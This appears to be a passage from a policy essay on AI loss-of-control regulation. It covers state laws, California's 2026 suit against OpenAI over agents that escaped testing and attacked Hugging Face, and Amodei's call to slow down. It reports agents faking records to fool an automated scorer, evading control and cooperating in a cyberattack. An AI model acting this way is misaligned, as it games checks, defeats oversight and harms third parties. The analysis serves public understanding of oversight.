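| Scenario | California and New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| An AI gives a terrorist expert help with a biological weapon | Covered | Covered |
| A gang lets an agent attack hospitals and doesn't supervise it | Covered | Covered |
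| A gang supervises the agent closely throughout the attack | Probably not covered | Covered |
| The hospital's own agent locks the team out, and patients die | Covered | Covered |
| A faulty update makes the agent fail in thousands of hospitals at once | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| People hand control to AI gradually over many years | Not covered, because there is no single incident | Unclear |

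Surprisingly, the state laws might not cover an attack by a gang that closely supervises its AI agents. In most of the attacks Anthropic investigated in 2026, people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. If a court decided that this was meaningful oversight, even a very destructive attack might fall outside the laws' definition. Both states also exclude lawful activity by the federal government, which might include replacing soldiers with obedient machines before a coup, though not the coup itself.

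The reporting rules mainly cover harm that has already happened. In both California and New York, a developer must report a loss of control that causes death or injury. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York. Both states require them to alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

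The July attack injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents' deception qualified. The agents faked records during a hacking test, mainly to fool an automated scorer, and lawyers could dispute whether that counts. But a government should want to hear about a harmless escape, because there is still time to act on it.

Both laws better address what happens inside AI companies. Large developers must explain how they manage the risks of using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. By default, they must also send the state a summary of their assessments of these risks every three months. These requirements matter more for loss of control than for misuse by customers, because customers can't use a model before its release.

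Neither state requires specific safeguards. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, and in New York penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can and that transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. That is a good reason to start with transparency, but a company with a weak framework can still comply with the law. The approach also works less well for misalignment, because there is no settled way to measure whether an AI would undermine human control, so the public may learn very little from even an honest assessment.

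### Who is responsible when nobody meant any harm?

Prosecutors know whom to charge when a criminal orders a cyberattack, but nobody ordered the attack on Hugging Face. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack under two general laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances.

The California Attorney General's Office, in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, rejects talk of "rogue" AI. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly knew that its models could be destructive and deceptive, removed their safeguards, and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. On this view, OpenAI is responsible because it knew of the danger and went ahead, regardless of the agents' goals and even though the company didn't want an attack. David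 Krueger made the same point about AI accidents in general.

The office's announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), adds that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from unsafe experiments. This principle is familiar from factories that pollute rivers, and it seems just as reasonable for AI companies. The companies choose the tests and profit from the models, while the owner of a hacked website has no say in either.

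"Entirely foreseeable" may still be too strong. Even Ajeya Cotra titled her essay about it *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. But after the warning signs in May and June, OpenAI could certainly have foreseen that some agents would get out. It is much less clear that it could have foreseen hundreds of them cooperating to attack another company, and the court may have to decide how specific a warning has to be for the harm to count as foreseeable.

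Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the complaint's allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests, but told the public about only 27 incidents. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI also allegedly refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report and commissioned an independent one, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found. If other companies have found the same problem, that is a weak defence of OpenAI, but it is a reason to investigate them too.

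California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the total would be $400,000, a tiny sum for OpenAI. A court could also count differently, for instance by the number of people misled. California also wants the court to make OpenAI return any money it gained improperly and stop the alleged practices. An order that changed how OpenAI runs its tests would probably matter more than the fines.

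If a company expects the state to use its admissions against it in suits like this, it may look less hard for incidents or describe them as vaguely as it can. California and New York both keep incident reports out of public records, which should help, but officials can still pass them to other parts of government. Lawmakers could offer lower penalties to companies that report early and in full, since the most careful company might otherwise be the easiest to sue.

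The case also leaves unsettled how much responsibility ordinary users bear. If the hospital's agent attacked a neighbouring clinic, the developer might blame the hospital for giving it too much access. The RAISE Act expressly lets large developers argue that someone else was responsible, and it doesn't give the clinic a right to sue under it.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies give themselves more time (Amodei, 2026). He mentions misuse and economic disruption as well as loss of control, but his two reasons for changing his mind mainly concern loss of control. The first is that AI has begun to speed up the development of new AI, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The second is the July attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents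 could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts get employee-like access to an AI company. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
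- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify them.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous agents from models that weak. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. That is plausible, but it depends on whether companies use the time to understand their models better or only to build more data centres.

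Slowing down would help less with misuse. Hospitals would have more time to fix their networks before stronger models arrive, but criminals could keep using existing models. Embedded evaluators could help more. An evaluator with employee-like access might notice an executive secretly training a model to be loyal to him, which customers and outside testers would probably miss.

So far, the companies have promised much less than a slowdown. Franzen (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* that Anthropic committed to the evaluators but not to slower training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours that the industry should pace itself, and also promised evaluators.

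Critics suspected a commercial motive. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who read the essay as a case for ending open source and concentrating "enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". A leading company stands to gain from rules that hold back its challengers. That is a good reason for someone other than the leading companies to set the limits, though it doesn't make Amodei wrong about the danger.

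Berkowitz also warns that so much money is at stake that companies may not restrain themselves, particularly if they aren't sure their rivals will. This seems to be the most serious objection. A company that slows down alone loses customers, and the world gets little extra safety if a less careful rival overtakes it. Amodei's plan takes this into account by making the limits on speed depend on coordination, but that means no company can carry out the part most likely to reduce the risk on its own.

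The American government has so far preferred voluntary measures. At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

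In November, Amodei asked for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and general pacing of the most advanced models. He reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. He still rejects a complete pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Risk assessments and testing could cover both pathways, but the speed limits are aimed mainly at loss of control, because a terrorist could misuse a sufficiently capable AI even if it can't improve itself.
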